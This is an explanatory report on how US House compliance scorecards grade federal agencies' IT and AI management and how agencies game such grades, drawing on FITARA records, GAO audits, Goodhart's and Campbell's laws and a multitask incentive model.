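# Compliance scorecards for government AI programs and how agencies game them

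## What a compliance scorecard is and who grades federal agencies

A compliance scorecard is a published set of grades for how far organisations meet stated requirements. The best-known one in Washington grades 24 federal agencies on how they manage information technology (IT). A House of Representatives committee began issuing it in November 2015 to see whether agencies were carrying out the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of December 2014. Both the law and the scorecard are known as FITARA. The same agencies now face many rules on artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 94 that apply government-wide. Anyone who wants to grade agencies on AI has to ask whether grades improve how agencies manage the technology or mostly improve the reports they write about it.

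According to the House Oversight Committee's *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2018), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would have gone from a D to an A in six months if committee staff had not changed their scoring method. It got a C because the staff had added a new area and started marking down agencies whose chief information officer does not report to the agency's head. Part of the rise came from the savings HHS reported from reviewing its IT spending, which grew from $148 million in November 2017 to $4.3 billion in May 2018. Its grade in that area went from F to A.

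It seems unlikely that the department saved billions in six months, since its IT budget for three years was about $17 billion. More plausibly, staff counted savings from earlier years that nobody had reported, or used a broader definition of savings, or one of the two figures was wrong. The department would get the same A whichever explanation is true.

### Components, indicators and what they stand for

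A scorecard is made up of graded components, each with its own data source and a formula that is applied to an indicator. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, defines an indicator as "a measurable value that indicates the state or level of something". The definition is in Circular A-11 (OMB, 2025), OMB's instructions to agencies on budgets and performance.

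It is difficult to choose what a scorecard should measure. In 2018, one FITARA component used the share of an agency's software projects that planned to deliver working functions every six months. The committee wanted agencies to discover that a project was failing before they had spent several years and a great deal of money on it. A plan to deliver every six months is some evidence that an agency will do so, though such a plan is easy to make. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) called this synecdoche, taking a part to stand for the whole. They wrote that government by targets also assumes that problems of measurement and gaming do not matter.

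How much a part can tell about the whole depends on what sort of thing it is. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to help decide claims for a disability benefit. A scorecard could grade it on any of these:

| Kind of measure | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input: people, money or time | The agency has appointed a chief AI officer | Whether the officer has any staff or power |
| Paperwork: a document that exists | An impact assessment is on file | Whether anyone changed the system because of it |
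| Activity: work that people did | Staff tested the system on old claims before launch | Whether the test could have caught the errors that matter |
| Result: a change for the public | Fewer people wrongly lose the benefit | Whether the AI safeguards caused the change |

Three of these match OMB's categories of input, output and outcome indicators. OMB has no separate category for paperwork, but a filed document would probably count as an output or a milestone. OMB says an agency that uses outputs as performance indicators should have evidence that they are correlated with outcomes, or else a clearly argued reason to think so. It also treats compliance levels as an intermediate outcome, most useful where research has shown a strong link to the final outcome. By that standard, anyone who grades agencies on impact assessments should have some evidence that agencies with assessments wrongly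 deny fewer claims.

It can be impractical for a scorecard to measure only results. To know which denials were wrong, somebody has to decide a sample of claims again. Counting successful appeals takes less work, but the count also falls if claimants give up appealing. OMB acknowledges in the same circular that a programme's effect on final outcomes can be so small, and so mixed up with other causes, that an intermediate measure makes more sense. Inputs and paperwork are also easier to report because an agency controls them and can report on them this quarter.

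The AI requirements also lean heavily toward procedures. GAO's summary lists nine duties for agencies in general, including a yearly inventory of AI uses, a published AI strategy, internal policies and a chief AI officer. None of the nine requires a particular result for the people AI systems affect.

GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary for officials, defines performance measurement as the continuing collection of figures on how a programme is doing against its goals. All of these grades fall into that category. Programme evaluation is a separate study of whether the programme works and why. Its strictest form, impact evaluation, estimates what would have happened without the programme. A scorecard published twice a year can measure performance, but it cannot evaluate the programme.

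### Who grades, who reports and who can check

Congress passes the laws. Staff of the House Oversight Committee then pick the areas to grade, choose a scoring method for each, and direct GAO to collect the data and calculate the scores. The staff have said they prefer areas where the data are public and regularly updated. That is sensible, but it also favors areas that agencies already report on. The scorecard also depends on the committee's interest. In November 2026, *Walkinshaw wants congressional oversight to include FITARA reboot* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that a House Democrat from Virginia wanted the incoming majority to bring the scorecard back.

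Agencies supply most of the scorecard's numbers themselves. A chief information officer (CIO), the official responsible for an agency's IT, rates the risk of each major investment and certifies that software projects deliver in small steps. For years agencies sent such figures to the IT Dashboard, a public OMB website on the cost, schedule and risk of technology investments. *Information Technology* (Harris, 2022), testimony given on GAO's behalf, identifies the sources of the eight components in place in December 2021. Five drew on the Dashboard, one on agencies' written answers to the committee, one on their organisation charts and one on a tracker at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. In Federal News Network's *OMB to refresh the Federal IT Dashboard* (2026), Kristine Lam, who worked for both the federal CIO's office and the House committee, described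 the Dashboard as "manually self-reported data" that was out of date by the time it was published and sometimes wrong. OMB began to wind the site down in April 2026.

The chief AI officer is the AI counterpart of the CIO and coordinates an agency's use of the technology. Each year agencies must compile an AI use case inventory, a list of the ways they use AI. OMB writes the guidance for the inventories and is the first to review them. It also requires extra safeguards for the highest-stakes uses.

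Self-certification is a graded organisation's own statement that it has met a requirement. An independent check is a measurement by someone else, such as GAO or an inspector general, an auditor who sits inside an agency but has legal protection from its management. In September 2026, for instance, the inspector general for tax administration rated the Internal Revenue Service's cybersecurity programme "not effective" while crediting it with improvements, according to *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still 'not effective,' watchdog says* (Bracken, 2026).

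A single scorecard can combine self-certification with assessments by inspectors general. In the House Oversight Committee's *COR Biannual Scorecard* (2022), the software component relied on self-certification, and 17 of 24 agencies earned an A. The cybersecurity component relied on inspectors general's assessments of 23 agencies, of which one earned an A and ten failed. The two components measure different things, so the gap in grades may only mean that agencies are better at software than at security.

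GAO made a fairer comparison by calculating the risk of 53 technology investments and checking each result against the CIO's own rating from April 2025. *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the two matched on 27 investments and that GAO found more risk than the CIO on 24. The CIO therefore saw more risk on at most two, whereas random errors would have been split more evenly.

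Independent checks also have limits, because GAO relies on agencies for information and cannot order them to act. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies supplied incomplete information and two did not engage at all when GAO audited how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, had handled data. In December 2023, GAO made 35 AI recommendations to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 agencies had carried out four.

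Even an independent checker may grade paperwork rather than practice. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) scores OMB's guidance and four agencies' documents on whether they addressed, partially addressed or did not address 15 legal requirements for agencies' yearly reviews of their own goals. An agency could pass that check with a good manual and a perfunctory review. GAO also checked whether the four agencies had carried out the reviews, and found that none had fully done so.

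GAO's independence is also in dispute. GAO audits OMB, and on December 1, 2026, a Senate committee voted along party lines to advance the nomination of OMB's deputy director, Eric Ueland, to a 15-year term as head of GAO (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). Ueland had told senators in November that he would be impartial. Democrats pointed to his ties to OMB director Russell Vought, who has said that GAO "shouldn't exist" (Bracken, 2026, *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'*).

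### Four things that people call gaming

Gaming means raising a reported measure without a matching improvement in what it represents, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. In ordinary use the word is broader and covers some conduct that is harmless and some that is fraudulent. To distinguish these, suppose a scorecard grades agencies on the share of their listed high-impact AI uses, those that can seriously affect people's rights or safety, that have an impact assessment on file. An agency lists 20 such uses and has 10 assessments, so it scores 50%. A year later it scores 100%.

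At best, staff carried out ten more assessments and fixed what they found. But the assessments may have already existed in various offices' files, and the chief AI officer's staff may have tracked them down. In that case, the agency's record-keeping has improved and the new figure is more accurate, but the AI systems have not changed. It would be unfair to call this gaming, but also wrong to credit the scorecard with making the systems safer.

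Staff may instead have written ten new assessments in hours they used to spend watching how the systems behaved once in use. This shift of effort from unmeasured to measured work is called effort substitution. The measured work has improved, but whether the public gains depends on what the agency stopped doing. Christopher Hood, who studied English health targets with Bevan, calls the damaging version "output distortions", where staff meet the target at the expense of substantive quality. REF's *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management*, a summary of his research for the UK's national assessment of universities, uses the phrase.

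Exploiting a definition takes less work. An agency with 20 high-impact uses and ten completed assessments can decide that the other ten uses are not high-impact because an employee signs off on each decision. Removing them from the list raises its score from 50% to 100%. This may be the right reading of the rule, but it becomes gaming when the employee signs whatever the system recommends and the agency knows that the label no longer fits the risk.

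Falsification is gaming by reporting something known to be untrue, such as ten assessments that describe tests nobody ran, signed by someone who knew they were false. Many false reports come from confusion instead. GAO attributed the CIOs' low risk ratings to slow updates and to rating processes that took longer than OMB's guidance allowed. Those ratings were wrong, but GAO's explanation doesn't imply that anyone lied.

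An official at the US Agency for International Development told Federal News Network that the CIO's office had worked with GAO to learn the exact intent behind each metric, then sped up updates to close earlier gaps (*CIO reporting, working capital funds remain outliers in agency IT modernization progress*). The office was probably doing some conscientious reporting of work already under way and some tailoring of its updates to raise its grade. The grade would look the same in either case.

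Telling the explanations apart requires evidence from outside the grade, and a different kind for each. Dates on the underlying records separate new work from old work newly reported. For HHS's $4.3 billion, a list of the savings with the year and contract behind each would help considerably. An analyst can detect a change of definition by running the old formula and the old list on the new data, much as the committee's staff did when they calculated that HHS would have had an A. Effort substitution shows up only in work that the scorecard leaves out, so an analyst has to check the monitoring logs or the complaints as well as the assessments.

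An independent check of a sample, such as GAO's review of 53 investments, shows how far reports differ from actual practice and in which direction. To find out why they differ, an investigator also needs test logs, drafts, emails and interviews with the people who signed the reports. An inspector general can demand this kind of material, but scorecard data never includes it.

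## Theory: when a grade changes practice and when it changes only the report

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a government uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more likely the number is to "distort and corrupt" the work it is supposed to track. Researchers now call this Campbell's law. The paper is the published version of a talk he gave in May 1974, at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, about how to find out whether government programmes work.

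Campbell claimed both that the number gets less accurate and that the work gets worse. Police statistics gave him examples of both. Some departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that officers solve. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also help a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell relied on, believed that many of these confessions were false. Burglars who confessed to more crimes were punished less, so the pressure to raise the clearance rate affected justice as well as the statistics.

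Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on votes, whereas until recently nobody had used the census to decide much.

On that reasoning, an agency should report its AI use cases most honestly while nobody grades its inventory. But people take little care over numbers they think nobody uses. In *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*, a 2001 briefing for managers in Britain's National Health Service, Goddard and Smith thought manipulation was most likely where staff consider a measure unimportant and don't want to spend time getting the data right.

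Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account of the law's origin, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalled that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and that in most countries the worst breakdown was in the measure chosen as the target. This led him to remark that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the first reference to the law to a paper for the bank's July 1975 conference in Sydney, which he later reprinted (Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*).

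Goodhart described his law as a "throwaway line" based on limited observation. Chance may also explain part of what he saw. If a central bank picks the measure with the best past fit, some of that fit was probably luck, and the relationship will tend to look worse later even if nobody reacts to the target. A committee has the same problem if it picks a scorecard indicator because it was correlated with good management in the past.

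Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of Strathern (1997), an anthropologist writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own claim was weaker, because he described only a tendency. A measure can lose some of its value and still be worth collecting.

He also pointed out that whoever sets a target often wants to show that it has been met, and may therefore overlook manipulation. Bevan and Hood describe a cynical version, in which central government colludes with the organisations that game its targets. A congressional committee may instead be tempted to show that agencies have missed their targets when the other party runs them.

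### The multitask model

Neither law explains why one grade should work better than another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain the difference by how people divide their effort. In their model, a worker splits effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Effort is a burden to the worker, who keeps adding it to a task until the burden of a little more would equal the reward.

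One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill basic skills. Suppose the employer can measure basic skills exactly and cannot measure higher-order thinking at all. The best reward for one unit of basic skills is then:

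reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is what the employer gains from one more unit of basic skills, and B₂ is the gain from one more unit of higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of one raises the cost of an extra unit of the other. C₂₂ is how fast the cost of teaching higher-order thinking rises as the teacher does more of it. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of higher-order teaching that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic skills. The employer should therefore pay what the extra basic skills are worth, minus the value of the higher-order teaching they displace. This amount can be zero or negative. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is higher than B₁.

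They also considered a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care, and a careless job is worthless. The builder finds an hour of careful work exactly as burdensome as an hour of hurrying, so any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the builder to spend every hour hurrying. The homeowner does best to pay a flat fee and ask for careful work. This works because the builder in the model is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are split between care and speed.

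If grades measured none of the careful work of managing AI, Congress would do better not to grade agencies on the rest. The actual situation is probably less extreme, because some grades measure part of that work.

### A worked illustration: practice and paperwork

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. An agency chooses an amount of practice, r (testing, monitoring and fixing its AI systems), and an amount of paperwork, p. It values each unit of practice at 10 for its own sake. Its grade is 0.5r + p, so a unit of paperwork raises the grade twice as much as a unit of practice.

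The stake, b, is how much the agency cares about one more point on the grade, whether because of headlines, hearings or bonuses. Effort costs (r² + p²)/2 + 0.6rp. Because of the squares, each further unit costs more than the last. The 0.6rp is there because the same people do both jobs, so more of one makes the other costlier. The agency picks r and p to make this as large as possible:

10r + b(0.5r + p) − (r² + p²)/2 − 0.6rp

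One more unit of practice brings in 10 + 0.5b and costs r + 0.6p. One more unit of paperwork brings in b and costs p + 0.6r. The agency adds to each until the gain equals the cost:

r + 0.6p = 10 + 0.5b

p + 0.6r = b (if it does any paperwork at all)

When b is 0, the agency would gain nothing from the first unit of paperwork and lose 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it does none. Then r is 10 and the grade is 5.

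As b rises from 0, paperwork stays at zero at first and practice is 10 + 0.5b. Paperwork becomes worthwhile when b exceeds 0.6r, which is 0.6 × (10 + 0.5b). That happens at b = 6/0.7, or about 8.6, when practice is about 14.3.

Beyond that point both equations hold. Substituting p = b − 0.6r into the first gives 0.64r = 10 − 0.1b, so practice (r) now falls as the stake (b) rises. At b = 40, practice is about 9.4, paperwork (p) is about 34.4, and the grade is about 39.

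| Stake (b) | Practice (r) | Paperwork (p) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 8.6 | 14.3 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 36 | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| 40 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 39.1 |

At a stake of 36, the grade is seven times what it was without a scorecard, but practice is unchanged. At a stake of 40, the burden of the agency's effort is 828, up from 50 at the start, and practice is slightly lower.

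A mild stake helps because this agency cares about practice anyway and would lose by pulling people off it to fill in forms, so the easiest way to get a better grade is to do more of the real work. Once the stake is high enough to make paperwork worthwhile, each extra point of stake adds 0.5 to the gain from practice, but it also brings in about 1.09 more units of paperwork, which add about 0.66 to the burden of practice.

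The harm depends on the formula. If the grade gave practice a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, practice would rise with every increase in the stake and reach 21.9 at b = 40. The dividing line is a weight of 0.6, the same number that links the two costs. Another way to reduce the harm is to give the paperwork to a separate office with its own staff. The 0.6rp term would then disappear, and practice at b = 40 would be 30. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An agency that pays for its new compliance office by cutting the testing team would get little of this benefit.

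A scorecard's effect also depends on how much the agency itself values practice. An agency that placed no value on practice would do none at any stake and earn its whole grade from paperwork. One that valued it at 2 per unit would start with 2 units of practice, and the stake of 8.6 that was best for the first agency would cut this to about 1.8. So the same scorecard could improve practice at agencies that already care about it and slightly reduce it at reluctant ones.

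A grader could also try to correct for exaggeration. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, modelled a statistician who publishes a scoring formula to people who can inflate what they report, at a cost. When the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, people inflate each item in proportion to its weight in the formula. A statistician who knows these costs can subtract the expected inflation and produce accurate scores. But everyone still has to waste effort on inflating their reports, because an honest report would now score too low. Committee staff are also unlikely to know what exaggeration costs each agency.

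### How organisations game targets

In the illustration, paperwork is a single activity, but organisations can raise a score in many ways. Bevan and Hood describe three that were common in the Soviet economy. *Gaming in targetworld* (Hood 2006) draws on documents and interviews with senior officials to suggest that all three also appeared under the targets the British government introduced in 1998.

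A threshold effect occurs when organisations aim for a cut-off. Suppose agencies get an A for testing 90% of their high-impact AI uses. An agency that has tested 88 of its 100 uses will test the two simplest of the remaining 12. The grade gives it no reason to test the other ten, which may well be the most likely to hurt someone. An agency that has tested 99 can let testing lapse on nine and keep its A. An agency that has tested 89 uses thoroughly also gets a lower grade than one that has tested 90 badly.

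Ratchet effects come from basing next year's target on this year's result. Suppose an agency has 40 unmonitored AI systems and could fix them all this year. If the committee expects improvement every year, the agency does better to fix ten a year, which lowers its first-year result but lets it report progress four years running. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove, who wrote that a wise Soviet director would beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

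Output distortion is the damaging form of effort substitution. An agency graded on how many systems it tests could swap a two-week test involving real claimants for a one-day scripted test. It would test far more systems but learn less about each.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A committee can avoid the ratchet by setting the same standard for every agency, but this strengthens the threshold effect. Basing targets on each agency's own past results brings the ratchet back.

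Peter Smith, an economist at the University of York, gives a longer list of eight side effects of publishing performance figures in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (1995), to which Goddard and Smith added complacency. Smith uses "gaming" only for strategic behaviour, such as holding back to get an easier target. He calls neglecting what nobody measures "tunnel vision", which largely overlaps with output distortion. The other seven appear below, with invented examples.

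| Side effect | What happens | Example in an AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-optimisation | One unit meets its own target at the expense of the whole organisation | A claims office uses AI to decide cases faster, and the appeals office, which has no grade, gets the extra disputes |
| Measure fixation | Staff pursue the measure and not its purpose | A rule requires a reply to every appeal within five days, so the agency sends an automatic one |
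| Myopia | Staff favour results that show up soon | Managers pay for this year's impact assessments and not for a five-year study of wrong denials |
| Complacency | An average result removes the wish to improve | An agency with a C sees that most others have one too, and leaves its monitoring alone |
| Misrepresentation | Staff report something other than what happened | An agency records a vendor's sales demonstration as a test before deployment |
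| Misinterpretation | Readers draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate figure | An agency with three high-impact uses appears better run than one with 200 |
| Ossification | The measure stops people adopting better methods | Staff keep checking accuracy on old cases after the agency has moved to AI agents that take actions |

Only some of these are gaming. Misinterpretation is a mistake by the reader, and ossification happens when nobody updates the scorecard.

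Goddard and Smith also drew up a chart of remedies and the problems each would ease or worsen. Yearly improvement targets, for example, counter complacency but encourage people to hold back. Only two remedies help with all nine problems: involving staff at every level, and not relying exclusively on indicators for control. The chart reflects the two economists' judgement, not measurements, but the second remedy agrees with the worked illustration, where a lower stake removes the reason for paperwork.

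Bevan and Hood suggest keeping some details of the measurement secret until afterwards, as with speed cameras that may or may not be switched on. They also want someone to check the data regularly. Such checks deter misreporting only if the chance of detection and the penalty together outweigh what an agency gains from misreporting.

### The case for publishing grades

A grade can improve practice even when agencies game it. At a stake of 20 in the illustration, paperwork rises from zero to 12.5 units and makes up two-thirds of the grade, but practice is also 25% higher than it would be without the scorecard. In this example, any stake between 0 and 36 produces more practice than no stake.

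The best argument for grades may be that they direct managers' attention. No agency head can follow all 94 of the government-wide AI requirements. Bevan and Hood describe the usual alternative to grades as a double bind, in which managers face conflicting and partly unstated objectives and fail whatever they do. A grade at least tells managers what to do. Focusing on the measured work is tunnel vision if it crowds out something more important, but it is an improvement if everyone had been neglecting that work. An LSE page quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins, who credited England's hospital targets with concentrating managers' effort on waiting times and so reducing them.

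A grade can also work through reputation, even if no money depends on it. Few people will read a long audit of one agency's IT, but a reporter or a member of Congress can use a D. When agencies are ranked, one that says its job is too hard has to explain why a similar agency did better.

It may even help that a bad grade has such mild consequences. Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998) warned in *The NHS Performance Framework* that managers may ignore data that carry no incentives, and that people whose livelihoods depend on the data may misreport them. Embarrassment falls between these extremes, and is perhaps enough to make managers act without giving them much reason to misreport. But it depends on somebody paying attention, and an agency head who expects to leave in a year, or whose supporters dislike the committee, may not care.

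Grades can also help officials who already wanted the change. A chief AI officer who has asked for a testing team for two years can show the agency's head an F to support the request. The worked illustration leaves out this effect because it holds the value of practice at 10 whatever the grade. If the F led the agency's leaders to value practice at 15, then at b = 40 practice would be 17.2 instead of 9.4, despite the paperwork.

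Even a crude indicator can start a useful inquiry. Goddard and Smith describe a hospital whose patients stay longer than those at comparable hospitals. An investigation might find that doctors do their rounds too late in the day for staff to arrange transport home. Staff could not have learned this from the figure alone, but without it, perhaps nobody would have looked. Goddard and Smith call indicators "can-openers" for this reason. Likewise, an official who has to write an impact assessment may ask for the first time whom the system could harm. Where paperwork makes practice easier, the 0.6 in the illustration would be negative, and a higher stake would raise both.

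Bevan and Hood argue that targets need redesigning, and that the alternatives, such as special grants or direct orders from the centre, have long records and many faults of their own.

### What each account predicts

All these accounts predict that grades will rise, so we can't tell from a rising grade which one is right. Goddard and colleagues made a related point about British waiting times, where the government judged its scheme a success by the same figures it had told hospitals to improve, which is circular. A proper test needs evidence that doesn't come from the scorecard.

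| Account | What outside evidence should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | The indicator goes along with good management less closely after grading begins, and declines more than similar ungraded indicators | The match stays as close as before |
| Campbell's law | The more officials rely on a number, the less accurate it becomes and the worse the work behind it gets | Heavily used numbers are as accurate as ignored ones, and the work holds up |
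| Multitask model | Ungraded work shrinks where the same staff do both jobs, and practice improves under mild stakes but declines under strong ones | Ungraded work holds up, or practice keeps improving as the stakes rise |
| Threshold and ratchet effects | Scores bunch just above the cut-offs, and agencies improve in small steps when targets follow past results | Scores show no bunching, and agencies often beat their targets by a wide margin |
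| Reputation | Independent measures improve after publication, and by more than when agencies get the same results in private | Only the reported figures improve, or unpublished agencies improve as much |
| Leverage | A bad grade brings the responsible official more staff, money or authority, and independent measures improve afterwards | Only the team that prepares the reports grows |

Some agencies with the worst grades will have had an unusually bad year and would improve without any scorecard. Their recovery is therefore weak evidence for reputation or leverage unless similar ungraded organisations did not recover. Budgets and organisation charts could provide evidence for leverage by showing whether a chief AI officer gained a testing team after the agency received an F or had won approval for one before then.

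## The record of FITARA grades, 2015 to 2026

Congress and the White House had both publicly graded agencies before FITARA. In 2000 Stephen Horn's House subcommittee began giving agencies letter grades for computer security, and the full committee under Tom Davis continued this for most of the decade. Staff relied mainly on the annual reports that agencies and their inspectors general filed under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002. The government-wide grade rose from an F for 2002 to a C for 2007. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Bruce Brody, a former federal security chief, argued that the law's reporting rules measured planning for security rather than security itself.

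Under President George W. Bush, OMB gave each large agency a red, yellow or green light every quarter on five management goals, such as financial management and electronic government. Each goal had one light for current status and another for progress. From 2002 to 2008 OMB also rated about 1,000 individual programmes with the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire of about 25 questions in which results counted for half the score. Programmes without adequate measures or data were rated "results not demonstrated". The Obama administration dropped the ratings.

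FITARA became law in December 2014 as part of the yearly defence bill. It gave the CIOs of 24 large agencies a bigger say over IT spending, though much of the law does not apply to the Defense Department. Agencies' implementation plans were due in August 2015. Federal News Network (2015) reported that month that the House committee might grade agencies on how well they followed the plans, and that Dave Powner of GAO thought grades would push them to do better. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Federal Information Technology Reform Act’s (FITARA) Role in Reducing IT Acquisition* (2015) records a joint hearing of two subcommittees on November 4 about measuring agencies' progress. In that month's scorecard, the committee graded figures that agencies reported to OMB, not the plans. Seven of the 24 got a C or better.

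### The components and their formulas

The first scorecard had four components, and committee staff later added, altered and dropped several. The formulas below come from the House Oversight Committee's scorecards of May 2018 and July 2022.

| Component | Formula | Data source | Graded by rank? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental development | Share of software projects that plan to deliver working functions every six months | CIOs' reports on the IT Dashboard | No | From November 2015 |
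| Risk management | Share of spending on major investments that the CIO rates yellow or red | CIOs' ratings on the IT Dashboard | Yes | From November 2015 |
| Portfolio savings | Total savings reported, divided by the last three years' IT budget | Agencies' own savings files | Yes | From November 2015 |
| Data centres | Half for savings against a goal, half for efficiency measures, with a higher grade for agencies that made over half their planned closures | Agencies' quarterly reports | No | November 2015 to December 2021 |
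| CIO reporting line | A plus if the CIO reports to the agency's head or deputy, a minus if not | Organisation charts | No | From December 2016; the committee announced its end in July 2022 |
| Software licences | C for a complete, regularly updated inventory, A for also using it in buying decisions | GAO's follow-up on its own recommendations | No | From June 2017 until all 24 agencies passed in 2020 |
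| Working capital fund | A for a modernisation fund that the CIO controls, B for a plan to set one up, C or D for other funding, F otherwise | Agencies' letters to the committee | No | From May 2018 |
| Cybersecurity | Half inspectors general's ratings and half White House security targets; ratings alone in July 2022 | OMB's yearly security report and, in 2022, summaries sent to Congress | No | From 2019, after two previews |
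| Telecommunications | Share of phone and data services moved off expiring contracts, against a government-wide goal | The General Services Administration's tracker | No | From December 2020 |

A working capital fund lets an agency keep money it has saved and spend it on replacing old systems. The committee wanted CIOs to control such funds, but it gave a B to agencies that planned to set one up within the current or next fiscal year. The Department of Homeland Security got a B in May 2018 for a fund it planned for 2019, and it still had a B in July 2022. The Small Business Administration also started with a B and had an A by June 2019.

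The risk formula gives an agency a better grade for reporting more risk in its IT investments. In 2016 GAO had found that agencies understated the risk of almost two-thirds of the investments it reviewed, and the committee reasoned that a government with so many failed IT projects should be reporting more risk. An A can therefore mean that the CIO is candid or that the projects are in trouble. It can also depend on very few ratings. The National Science Foundation rated none of its major spending as risky in November 2017, all of it in May 2018, 17% in December 2019 and all of it again in July 2020. It had only about $60 million in major investments in 2018, so a handful of ratings could have caused these swings.

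The committee graded risk and savings on a curve, so an agency's grade depended on its rank among the others. In 2018 the top five agencies got an A, the next five a B, and so on down to four Fs. That May, the Social Security Administration's savings grade fell from an A to a B, even though its reported savings had risen from 9.4% to 10.2% of its IT budget, because HHS had overtaken it.

The savings formula also divides an agency's total reported savings since 2012 by only three years of its budgets. An agency that reported large savings long ago and has found little since can still score well.

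The reporting line is the simplest component because a reader can check it on an organisation chart. From May 2018, a minus also lowered an agency's overall grade by a full letter. Some agencies changed in response, but the Justice and Labor departments had a minus in every edition from December 2016 to July 2022. HHS got a plus in December 2018, when its CIO had begun reporting to the Secretary, but was back to a minus by June 2019.

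### How HHS would have had an A and got a C

The May 2018 scorecard doesn't show how staff combined the components into one grade, but a simple average seems to work. If an A counts as 4, a B as 3 and so on down to 0 for an F, the average rounded to the nearest letter matches the grades the committee gave HHS, the General Services Administration and the US Agency for International Development, the three agencies that would have had As without the changes in method.

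| HHS component | November 2017 | May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental development | A (91%) | A (99%) |
| Risk management | B (43% at risk) | A (93%) |
| Portfolio savings | F (0.4% of budget) | A (25.3%) |
| Data centres | F | C |
| Software licences | F | A |
| **Average of these five** | **1.4, a D** | **3.6, an A** |
| Working capital fund (new) | not graded | C |
| **Average of all six** | | **3.3, a B** |
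| Penalty for the CIO's reporting line | no penalty yet | one letter |
| **Grade the committee gave** | **D** | **C** |

HHS's component scores rose by 11 points in total. Four came from the savings grade, which rested on the department's sudden $4.3 billion. Another four came from software licences, where GAO had decided whether HHS had done the work. If the savings grade had stayed an F, HHS would still have received a B under the old method. Under the new method, its six components would have averaged 2.7, which rounds to a B, and the penalty would again have lowered it to a C. The doubtful savings therefore did not change the overall grade the committee published, although they would have raised it from a B to an A under the old method.

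### The grades over time

In Harris (2022), in *Biannual Scorecards Have Evolved and Served as Effective Oversight Tools*, the same GAO testimony that lists the scorecard's data sources, the number of agencies with a C or better runs as follows, out of 24:

| Year | First edition of the year | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | November: 7 |
| 2016 | May: 13 | December: 18 |
| 2017 | June: 18 | November: 19 |
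| 2018 | May: 15 | December: 18 |
| 2019 | June: 21 | December: 22 |
| 2020 | July: 24 | December: 24 |
| 2021 | July: 23 | December: 24 |

More than half the improvement came in the first 13 months, when the number rose from 7 to 18. After that it barely moved for two years, and it dropped in May 2018, mostly because the committee made the scoring stricter. In December 2021, half the agencies had an A or a B.

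In July 2022, 22 agencies had a C or better, and the other two, Defense and Transportation, each had a D+. In February 2024, 21 agencies had a C or better. In September 2024, 13 agencies got an A, more than in any earlier edition, ten got a B and only the Energy Department got a C. Government Executive's *Agencies score a record number of A's* reports that HHS and the State Department both rose from a D to an A in the seven months since the previous edition.

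### GAO's case that the scorecard works

Harris told the House subcommittee in January 2022 that the scorecards had been effective, and pointed to improvements in the components as well as the grades. Between November 2015 and December 2021, the share of software projects planning to deliver every six months rose from 58% to 81%. The share of IT dollars that CIOs flagged as needing more attention rose from 24% to 61%, and the number of CIOs reporting to the top of their agency rose from 12 to 16. Reported savings rose from $3.4 billion to $23.5 billion, about $7 billion of it from data centres and $1 billion from managing software licences. Three agencies had a complete licence inventory when the committee began grading licences in June 2017, and all 24 had one by December 2020.

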